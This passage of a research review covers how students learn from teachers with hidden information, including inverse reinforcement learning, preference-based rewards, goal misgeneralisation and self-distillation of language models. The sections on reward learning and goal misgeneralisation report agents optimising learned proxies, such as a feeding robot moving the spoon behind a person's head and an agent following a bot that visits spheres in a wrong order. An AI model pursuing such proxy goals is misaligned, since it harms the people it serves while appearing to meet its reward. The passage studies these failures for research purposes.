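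They also found that a teacher trained with extra noise in its movements could produce a better student, even though it was not the best policy for the conditions the student would face. One explanation is that such a teacher acts more cautiously and treats similar states alike, so a small error in the student's estimate does less harm. Adding noise is another way to weaken a teacher, and it doesn't require the developer to know what the student will find hard to see.

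Song and colleagues' theory concerns students whose observations nearly reveal the hidden state. It is less relevant to tasks in which the student must seek out information, and an informed teacher's labels are of little use for learning to do so. Reinforcement learning can discover this behaviour, as in Corners, but it failed to in the dark maze and in the game with the poisoned doors, where a useful action was rewarded only after a long series of other correct actions.

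### Demonstrations that include experiments

A student that clones an informed teacher doesn't learn to check because the teacher never checks, but imitation can teach checking. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) test this in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*. Their students never acted during training and learned only by imitating recordings of a teacher that ran experiments. The teacher changed variables in an unfamiliar system to find out which affected which, then used what it learned to achieve a goal.

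Once the students could act, they experimented too. They discovered and used causal links that had not appeared in any recording, and applied the same strategy to new sets of variables. Copying the teacher's most frequent final choices would not have been enough, because the right choice depended on the results of each student's own experiments.

In a more complicated task with images, students generalised better if the training data included written explanations of what the teacher was doing and why. With explanations, they could even learn which of several features mattered when those features always occurred together in the recordings, as the bowl and the cup did for the coffee-making robot. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a large language model trained only to predict text could apply an experimental strategy to new cases after being given a few examples with explanations.

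This comes closer than the other remedies to teaching the student what the teacher's goal requires of someone who lacks information, and the student needs no reward. But the teacher must start without the hidden information, or pretend to. For example, a company could ask its staff to answer customers before looking at their accounts, so the recordings show staff asking questions.

In the parcel example, if the teacher could not see the parcel and always checked, its clone would always check too. The clone would average 0.95 whether or not the lamp worked, passing the test that the informed teacher's clone failed. But it might also keep checking when the price rose to 0.20 and the lamp was still reliable, even though someone who wanted the parcel cheaply would not. To learn when checking is worthwhile, the student would need recordings of a teacher that knew no more than it did, with different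 prices and more and less reliable lamps.

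## Learning the teacher's goal instead of its actions

A student that knew what its teacher was trying to achieve could decide for itself when to check a shelf or switch on a light. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to provide that knowledge by inferring a reward that would explain the teacher's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that earns it. The student can then plan or train with the inferred reward, using only what it can see, and may choose actions that the teacher never took.

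In the parcel example, learning the teacher's goal could fix the mistake that cloning makes. A student that infers that the teacher wants the parcel, and knows what it gives up by checking, can work out that checking is better than following the lamp. But this only works if the student infers the right reward.

### Many rewards for one policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and there are always many. A reward of zero for every outcome, for example, makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They suggest choosing a reward that fits and makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This criterion is a rule of thumb, and the teacher may have wanted something else.

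Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, which doesn't change which policy is best. The ambiguity matters when two rewards favor the same actions in the recordings but different actions elsewhere, such as a reward for reaching the cup and a reward for reaching the place beside the bowl. Watching the teacher in more varied situations can distinguish them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the student acts for a person in a series of tasks, and the person gives a demonstration whenever the student does worse than the person would have.

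In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) show that a student can come close to the teacher's performance without recovering the teacher's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, so a student that matches the teacher's average total for each feature earns the same reward whatever the weights are. However, a student that lacks the teacher's information often can't match those totals. In Weihs and colleagues' game with the poisoned doors, the teacher finds the 2-point prize every time, which no uninformed student can do.

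### Telling goals from mistakes

To infer a reward from behaviour, the student must assume something about how the teacher turns rewards into actions. The simplest assumption is that the teacher always acts optimally, but people make mistakes, often systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the student has to infer the teacher's reward and its competence together. They define a planner, p, as a rule that turns any reward R into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the teacher's policy π if

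p(R) = π

Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

It would be natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this preference doesn't help. At least three absurd explanations are available for any policy:

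- The teacher wants nothing, and would act this way under any reward.
- The teacher gets a reward for each thing it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The teacher gets a penalty for each thing it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these programs contains little more than a description of the teacher's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because applying its planner to its reward reproduces the behaviour, so the absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation also gives an explanation of nearly the same length that produces the same behaviour. For example, a teacher that wants the parcel and is good at finding it behaves exactly like one that hates the parcel and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

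More observations would not help, since the argument already assumes that the student knows the teacher's policy exactly. But the argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail.

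They conclude that the student needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. A language model may have learned some of them from human text, so the result is a weaker objection to inferring goals with that background than from behaviour alone.

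A model of the teacher also has to include what the teacher knew. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a wrong model of how behaviour relates to reward as a separate problem from ambiguity. This problem can be serious when the teacher has information the student lacks. In the game with the poisoned doors, the locked door is safe and worth 1 point, and the unlocked ones are worth 2, −2 and −2. Suppose a student sees which doors the teacher opens but not what it finds, and assumes that the teacher can't tell the unlocked doors apart. The teacher then appears to prefer a gamble worth −2/3 on average to the safe door, so the student would conclude that the safe door is worth less than −2/3.

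### The value of a door nobody opens

If the student knows that the teacher can see the prize, its inferences will be correct, but they won't be enough for it to choose a door. Let v be the value of the safe door and l the value of each losing door. If the teacher always opens the door worth 2, the student can infer only that v and l are no higher than 2.

To decide what to do, the student has to compare the safe door with a random guess among the three unlocked doors. Assume it has been given the code. A guess is worth

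(2 + 2l) / 3

on average, so the student should open the safe door only if v is higher than this. With the true losses, it should do so if v is above −2/3. But the teacher would behave in the same way in every row of this table:

| Value of a losing door | Average value of a guess | Best choice if the safe door is worth 1 | Best choice if it is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −12.67 | Safe door | Safe door |
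| −2 (the true value) | −0.67 | Safe door | Guess |
| 0 | 0.67 | Safe door | Guess |
| 1 | 1.33 | Guess | Guess |

A longer record would not narrow this down. Adding the teacher's rewards to the record would not help either, because the teacher earns 2 points in every game.

The student therefore has to rely on what it believed beforehand. It might reasonably expect the same average value, m, from every door the teacher passed over, whether that door was safe or losing. It then expects a guess to earn (2 + 2m)/3, which is more than the m it expects from the safe door whenever m is below 2, so it always guesses. This student has learned everything it can from the recordings about the teacher's goal, but it still earns −2/3 per game, the same as a clone.

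The parcel example was easier because the student knew the penalties for checking and for going to the wrong shelf. Recordings of an informed teacher often omit such penalties. For example, staff who can see a customer's account might promise a refund by Friday, but their chats don't show how much worse giving a wrong date is than asking the customer to wait.

Different demonstrations could supply some of the missing values. If the prize varied from game to game, the teacher would switch to the safe door whenever the prize was worth less than 1, which would reveal v. If the teacher couldn't see the prize, its choice of the safe door would show that v was higher than the value of a guess, which is the comparison the student needs. A demonstration after each of the student's mistakes, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, might not help, because the informed teacher would open the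 winning door again.

### Proxies in learned rewards

People can also compare outcomes that no good teacher would produce. In preference-based reward learning, someone looks at pairs of recorded attempts and says which is better, and a network learns a reward that predicts these choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards it gives to attempts A and B, it predicts that the person will prefer B with probability

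exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

From a comparison between the safe door and a losing door, the student would learn something it could never learn from the teacher's play. But a learned reward, like a cloned policy, can rely on the wrong cues. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for it in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons per task from the true reward, so they contained no human error. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward. As a baseline, they trained another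 policy on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the much more successful one, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to favour a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

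As with the brake light, accuracy on held-out data did not reveal the problem. Training on a reward makes the problem worse, because it pushes the policy towards situations the reward overrates, which are often ones the comparisons didn't cover.

Another experiment used the feeding task, where the comparisons depended partly on whether the food reached the person's mouth. When the reward model could observe the food, the resulting policy succeeded in 97.3% of trials. When it couldn't, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model needed to observe the food to learn that spilling was bad. Yet a policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials without observing the food. So a student that lacks some information can fail to learn a goal, even when it could achieve that goal without the information.

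### Teachers that know someone is learning

Teachers can also change what they demonstrate to help the student learn their goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward is. Both therefore gain when the robot learns it. The paper proves that acting as they would alone can be a mistake for the person. Good joint strategies can include the person acting to inform the robot and the robot acting to learn.

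In the four-door example, the teacher loses 1 point if it opens the safe door once instead of the winning one. If this teaches the student to choose the safe door, the student gains 1 − (−2/3), or about 1.67 points, in every later game. That gain exceeds the teacher's loss the first time the student plays alone. A teacher that maximized only its own score in the current game would never open the safe door.

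The student also has to recognise that the teacher is teaching. If it assumes that the teacher is still maximising its own score, it will infer that the safe door is worth at least 2. It would then correctly choose the safe door when it had to guess, but it might also choose it in a later game where it could see the prize. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) computed solutions to larger versions of the cooperative game. In these solutions, the person taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, which earned the person a higher reward.

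These calculations assume ideal players. A human teacher would have to know that a student was watching and work out what the student couldn't see, which may be hard for someone who takes their own knowledge for granted. Nobody made old recordings with a particular student in mind. A student can also go wrong by treating everything the teacher does as a lesson. The children who copied a useless step with a stick may have done so because they thought the adult intended it.

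### The wrong goal under the right reward

Even if a student had exactly the right reward, training on it might not produce the right goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal. The usual example is still the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it too.

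Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment and several others in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless.

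They also found that one agent could learn two different wrong goals. Their agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and was used to train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic assigned the highest value to being at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept going through it all 114 times the agent reached it. It may therefore be misleading to ask which single goal a trained system has.

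Later work has confirmed the CoinRun result but complicated its interpretation. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5% for a program that moved right at random. The paper suggests that the difference came from avoiding obstacles. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin at all. If so, the agent missed coins because it had never learned to notice them, not because it preferred something else. Nothing in its training required it to notice them.

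Another of Langosco and colleagues' results needed more correction. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still chose the gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, and the agents had apparently learned to detect the goal through either the red or the green channel. Agents that differed only in their random seed for training could use different channels.

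Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects. Each agent's preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which one it would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one goal and then another continued to value features of the first. A student may therefore keep goals it learned before its teacher had any influence on it.

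More varied training is the best-tested remedy. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A policy trained to approximately maximise average reward can still do badly in rare levels like these, because they barely affect the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes minimising the worst shortfall from the best possible reward, so that rare levels matter as much as any others. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in its formal setting. In small grid worlds, methods based on this objective were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the ideal policy. All these remedies need training situations in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different actions.

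*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It could observe the reward it got for each correct visit and the penalty for each wrong one. During training, it sometimes shared the space with a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It had been rewarded only for visiting the spheres in the right order, but following the bot achieved that as long as the bot was reliable.

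Shah and colleagues also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, and the model in the examples asked the user for each value before answering. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked "What's 6?" A student that copied a teacher that always checked could similarly learn to ask whether or not it needed the information.

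Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) later found only a mild effect in a language model agent. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal. It did slightly worse in a simpler version with a key but no door, because the useless key still influenced its actions. The paper suggests that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt did not always override this association.

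## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer

A language model can often solve a problem it would otherwise fail if its prompt includes the solution. On-policy self-distillation tries to teach the model to succeed without the solution. One copy of the model, the student, attempts the problem without seeing the solution, and a second copy that does see it scores those attempts. Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works on the method. The two copies often also differ in how much they reason before answering, and this explains many of the student's gains. The gains therefore can't all be credited to the hidden information, even though both copies start as the same network.

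### From an attempt to an update

In Zhao and colleagues' version, OPSD, the student writes an attempt at a problem, and the teacher, which has seen a worked solution, scores each token. Training moves the student towards the teacher by reducing the KL divergence between their predictions at each token, averaged over the attempt. The teacher is a fixed copy of the model from before training. Its prompt tells it to read the solution and then solve the problem in its own way.

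The models were from the Qwen3 family, which can write a long block of reasoning before answering (thinking on) or answer directly (thinking off). Zhao and colleagues got the best results when the student wrote its attempts with thinking off and the teacher scored them with thinking on. The teacher's and student's predictions often differed more on stylistic words, such as connectives, than on mathematics, so they capped how much any one vocabulary item could add to the loss. Without the cap, the smallest model got worse as training went on.

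*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The teacher's prompt includes feedback, such as an error message from running the student's program or a successful attempt by the student at the same problem. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the student's function includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." This makes the teacher's predictions differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. The teacher's weights also slowly follow the student's during training, so the teacher can improve too.

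### The reported gains

Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with behavioural cloning of worked solutions and with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The table shows average scores in three mathematics competitions, with thinking on:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Cloning worked solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
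| Reinforcement learning, best checkpoint | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly helped the smallest model. For the larger models, it worked about as well as reinforcement learning while using one attempt of 1,024 tokens at each problem instead of eight attempts of up to 16,000. Small differences in the table mean little, because a competition may have only 30 questions. Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between two runs of the same model on such tests, although Zhao and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging 12 attempts at each question.

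SDPO did well outside mathematics. Hübotter and colleagues report an average of 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for reinforcement learning. On programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning. The advantage grew with model size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with reinforcement learning.

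Models trained with SDPO also wrote answers less than a third as long on average. In one chemistry example, the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues describe much of the longer reasoning as superficial. In mathematics, however, removing such hesitation can seriously hurt performance.

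### What the teacher's score measures

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, analyse the score that the student receives for each token it writes. When the teacher and student share the same weights, the score is

log [ model(token | problem, solution, text so far) / model(token | problem, text so far) ]

Each token's score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution, or how much seeing the solution raises the token's probability. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. But a token that is natural to write for someone who knows the answer may not help someone who doesn't.

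*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* describes a better target. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) defines an ideal teacher as one that imitates only those of the student's own attempts that end in a correct answer. If V is the student's chance of eventually getting the answer right, Bayes' rule gives this teacher's probability for a token as

student's probability × (V after the token) / (V before the token)

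Suppose the student has just made a mistake, and its chance of success is 30%. It would write "Wait" next with probability 0.20, and stopping to reconsider would raise its chance of success to 45%. The ideal teacher would give "Wait" a probability of 0.20 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.30. A teacher that can see the solution has little need to reconsider, so it might give "Wait" a probability of 0.02. The score for "Wait" is then log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, so training makes the student less likely to write it, even though writing it would help.

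The same problem arose in the parcel example, where the teacher never checked. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's attempts at competition problems. Words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds" got high scores, while "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" got very low ones. An earlier section showed that a student without the teacher's information can never gain part of the teacher's advantage. Here the student also risks losing the habit of checking, which it needs because it lacks that information.

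### Less doubt and fewer correct answers

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how often an informed model expresses uncertainty. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a set of 100 problems that it sometimes solved, and counted its uses of ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of uncertainty per answer |
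|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written while it could see the full solution. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When trained instead on 800 correct answers it had written without seeing a solution, it scored 51.0%. Since the answers in both sets were correct, the difference must come from how the model wrote them.

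The informed answers were also about six times shorter, so this experiment does not show that the missing expressions of doubt caused the damage. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a closer comparison, which trained models on 800 of their own reasoning traces with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. The same DeepSeek model fell from 50.0% to 30.0% on the 2024 AIME, and a base model with 8 billion parameters fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. The models also became worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. This suggests that these expressions are part of how a model searches, although suppressing them may have changed the reasoning in other ways.

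On-policy training did not prevent the problem. When Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with SDPO and showed the teacher full solutions, its AIME score fell by about 40%. Leaving the reasoning out of the solutions made the drop smaller, but the student still did worse than before training. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) report in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* that Kaur and colleagues also found that informed teachers can penalise words that signal reconsideration. Robert and Qader cite losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length.

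The results in chemistry may differ because the questions are more alike. Kim and colleagues argue that a student can learn a direct route to the answer when training covers a narrow range of tasks, but must be able to express doubt and change course on unfamiliar problems. Some expressions of doubt are unnecessary even in mathematics. When Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, it wrote fewer of them and its scores on new problems stayed about the same, whereas SDPO removed more of them and the scores fell.

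Shen and colleagues reversed the signal, so that the student moved away from the informed teacher. They combined this with a reward for correct answers, limited how strongly the signal could encourage any token, and switched it off when the teacher's predictions became too certain to give useful scores. On five mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 22.7% before training, 30.6% after self-distillation in the usual direction, 57.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 65.7% after the reversed method. The reversed method also beat reinforcement learning on the other four models, which had between 4 and 30 billion parameters.

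### An audit in four stages

Suppressed doubt explains how self-distillation can do harm, but it leaves open where the gains come from when there are any. Qiu and Agarwal followed the worked solution through four stages in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters:

- **Source:** can the teacher use the solution?
- **Encoding:** does the solution make the teacher's token probabilities more useful?
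- **Transmission:** does the student learn from them?
- **Expression:** does the student apply what it learned when it has no solution?

At the Source stage, the teacher clearly benefited from seeing the solution. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times, it succeeded 1.14% of the time with the problem alone, 1.70% with the solution to a different problem and 64.20% with the right solution. However, across the three models, only 45.7% of the improved answers to hard problems gave a self-contained derivation, while the rest depended on the solution in the prompt.

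The teacher was also good at recovering from a student's error. When the 4-billion-parameter model continued attempts that already contained an error, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 66.0% to 88.5%. But the teacher was poor at recognising errors. Even with the solution, the three models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the unfinished attempts that contained a mistake, and the two larger models flagged fewer than they did without the solution. A teacher can apparently recover by following the solution, without working out where the student went wrong.

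A model's verdict on an attempt may differ from what its token probabilities indicate, so in the Encoding stage Qiu and Agarwal examined the probabilities directly. Giving the teacher the solution increased its divergence from the student in every setting, but in most settings the divergence was barely better than chance at distinguishing incorrect attempts from correct ones. They also had the student write four continuations from a point just before an error, and used the informed teacher's scores to choose between them. Compared with choosing by the student's own probabilities, this raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% for the smallest model but made no reliable difference for the other two.

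For the Transmission stage, they trained students for about 16 passes over problems the students had failed in 12 attempts. With thinking off, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose by 25 to 48 percentage points. Most of this gain came from making occasional successes more frequent. On a stricter set of problems, which the models had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained students were right only 3.2% to 7.2% of the time with thinking off. With thinking on, the same students were right 61.7% to 78.2% of the time, so the problems were within their ability. These small sets allowed only about 6 to 30 updates, and longer training might have done more.

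In Zhao and colleagues' preferred setup, the teacher had two advantages over the student because it saw the solution and had thinking on. The most important result came from separating these advantages. Qiu and Agarwal kept the teacher's thinking on and the student's off, and varied only whether the teacher saw the solution. After 100 training steps, they tested the students with thinking off on five mathematics competitions. Students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15.21 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and 8.60 points at 8 billion. At 1.7 billion, the difference was 1.36 points, which could be chance.

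Students whose teacher saw the solution were ahead by one to two points after 20 steps but later fell behind. A likely reason is that a teacher with thinking on encourages the student to work through a problem, while seeing the solution makes the same teacher write as if there were nothing left to work out. Qiu and Agarwal call the gain from a thinking teacher "reasoning arbitrage", because the model gets better at answering directly by drawing on what it can already do when it thinks. When they tested the students with thinking on, as Zhao and colleagues had, the differences between the two kinds of teacher were small and mixed.

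Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that much of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's improvement came from distillation in which the teacher saw no solution. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, full reasoning traces added two percentage points. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers code as well as mathematics, and reports that removing the hidden information often changes little when teacher and student use different thinking modes. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher given the solution to a different problem can train a better student than a teacher given the correct solution.

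The Expression stage was a smaller pilot. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, marked an error in each of a set of failed attempts and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The teacher then wrote corrections, and students trained on the ones that led to the right answer. With more training, the students predicted corrections on new problems better, but they recovered from errors less often than students trained with OPSD. Training only on corrections also left the 4-billion-parameter model's average competition score 7.25 points below the untrained model's. The recovery test had at most 25 problems, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, which left little room for improvement.

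### Hidden records that help agents

The best evidence that hidden information itself can help comes from agents that use tools. Penaloza and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, while it planned trips and served a shop's customers. They kept its actions but left out its reasoning, because companies often hide the reasoning of their best models. Only the teacher, not the student, saw a record of these actions in its prompt.

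Their version of on-policy self-distillation rewards the student for completing tasks and subtracts a penalty for diverging from the teacher. Without the record, the teacher would be identical to the student and the penalty would be zero, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning. Comparing the method with reinforcement learning is therefore a nearly fair test of what the record adds.

They also developed π-Distill, which can train the teacher as well as the student. The teacher earns rewards for success but pays a penalty for acting in ways the student would not, as in Messikommer and colleagues' method. The table shows success rates for a student with 8 billion parameters, using the best setting of π-Distill for each task:

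| Training | Trip planning | Shop customers | Airline customers (no training on these) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Self-distillation with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill | 44.1% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

The test tasks were new, so the students could not have succeeded by memorising the records. The airline results varied a lot between training runs, and choosing the best settings somewhat inflates both methods' scores. Still, the improvement in trip planning is large, and π-Distill also beat a student that reached 32.3% after training on DeepSeek's full reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

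Records of actions may transfer better than worked solutions because more of their content applies to other tasks. One record might show an agent using an email address to find a customer's ID, then using the ID to find an order. The next customer has a different ID, but the student can find it in the same way. *dOPSD* (2026) describes an analysis by Zhu and colleagues that draws a similar distinction. If the hidden information is specific to one problem, the student can learn only a weak average of what the informed teachers do, but averaging preserves a rule that applies to many problems.

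### What to show the teacher

Giving the teacher more information makes it more accurate, but doesn't always produce a better student. Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on programming problems:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Result of running the program | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the student | 42.4% | 42.6% |
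| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt it was scoring | 39.3% | 44.5% |

When the teacher's prompt already included a successful attempt, adding the result of the student's program hardly changed the teacher's accuracy but improved the student by almost six points. A successful attempt shows one way to solve the problem, while the result shows what went wrong with the student's own program. Also including the student's attempt in the prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat that attempt.

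The best form of hidden information also depends on the method. When Penaloza and colleagues trained only the student in π-Distill, it learned to serve shop customers best from records that listed the tools DeepSeek had used but left out details such as names. These records changed the teacher's behaviour less, which made the teacher easier to copy. For self-distillation with reward, the fullest records usually worked best, but they worked worst for the 8-billion-parameter model in the shop, where they made the teacher diverge most from the student.

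*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* argues that in mathematics, the final answer alone doesn't give a teacher enough information to judge individual steps. But Tian and colleagues found that a full solution is not necessarily better than a more abstract description of it. A useful hint probably has to show the teacher which step to take next without making that step seem obvious.

### Half of the solution

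Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, tries to achieve this by showing the teacher only part of a solution. The method, AR-OPD, uses two teachers. One sees the first half of the reasoning without the final answer, and the other sees everything. For each token in the student's attempt, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the half-informed teacher's probabilities, half(v), for every possible next token v.
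2. Compute the fully informed teacher's probabilities, full(v).
3. Move from the first towards the second by a fraction λ, using logarithms:

   log target(v) = log half(v) + λ × [log full(v) − log half(v)] − constant

4. Train the student to match the target. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

At λ = 0 the student copies the half-informed teacher, and at λ = 1 it copies the fully informed one. Suppose the half-informed teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.30 and the fully informed teacher gives it 0.02. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the target at λ = 0.6 is about 0.06. The student learns to write "Wait" less often than the half-informed teacher would, but about three times as often as the fully informed one.

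Zhang found that scores from a teacher shown only the first half of a solution predicted whether an attempt was correct almost as well as scores from a teacher shown the whole solution. With the longest solutions, the teacher shown the whole solution solved fewer problems than the one shown half.

Zhang tested AR-OPD on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using seven tests of mathematics, programming, chemistry and medicine. The model's average score was 58.2% before training, 65.2% after training with the half-informed teacher, 67.9% with the fully informed teacher and 70.3% with AR-OPD. AR-OPD's gain over the fully informed teacher was largest on long answers, at 7.2 points for those of 768 to 1,024 tokens.

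The mathematics results are weaker than they look because the best scores on the two tests came from different values of λ. At λ = 0.8, the student scored 74.6% on MATH500, compared with 71.8% at λ = 1, but did no better on AMC23. At λ = 0.6, it scored 57.5% on AMC23, compared with 55.0% at λ = 1, but did no better on MATH500. Zhang also used only one family of models and did not try solutions to the wrong problems as a comparison. That comparison would have been useful because even random training signals can improve Qwen models, as Robert and Qader note.

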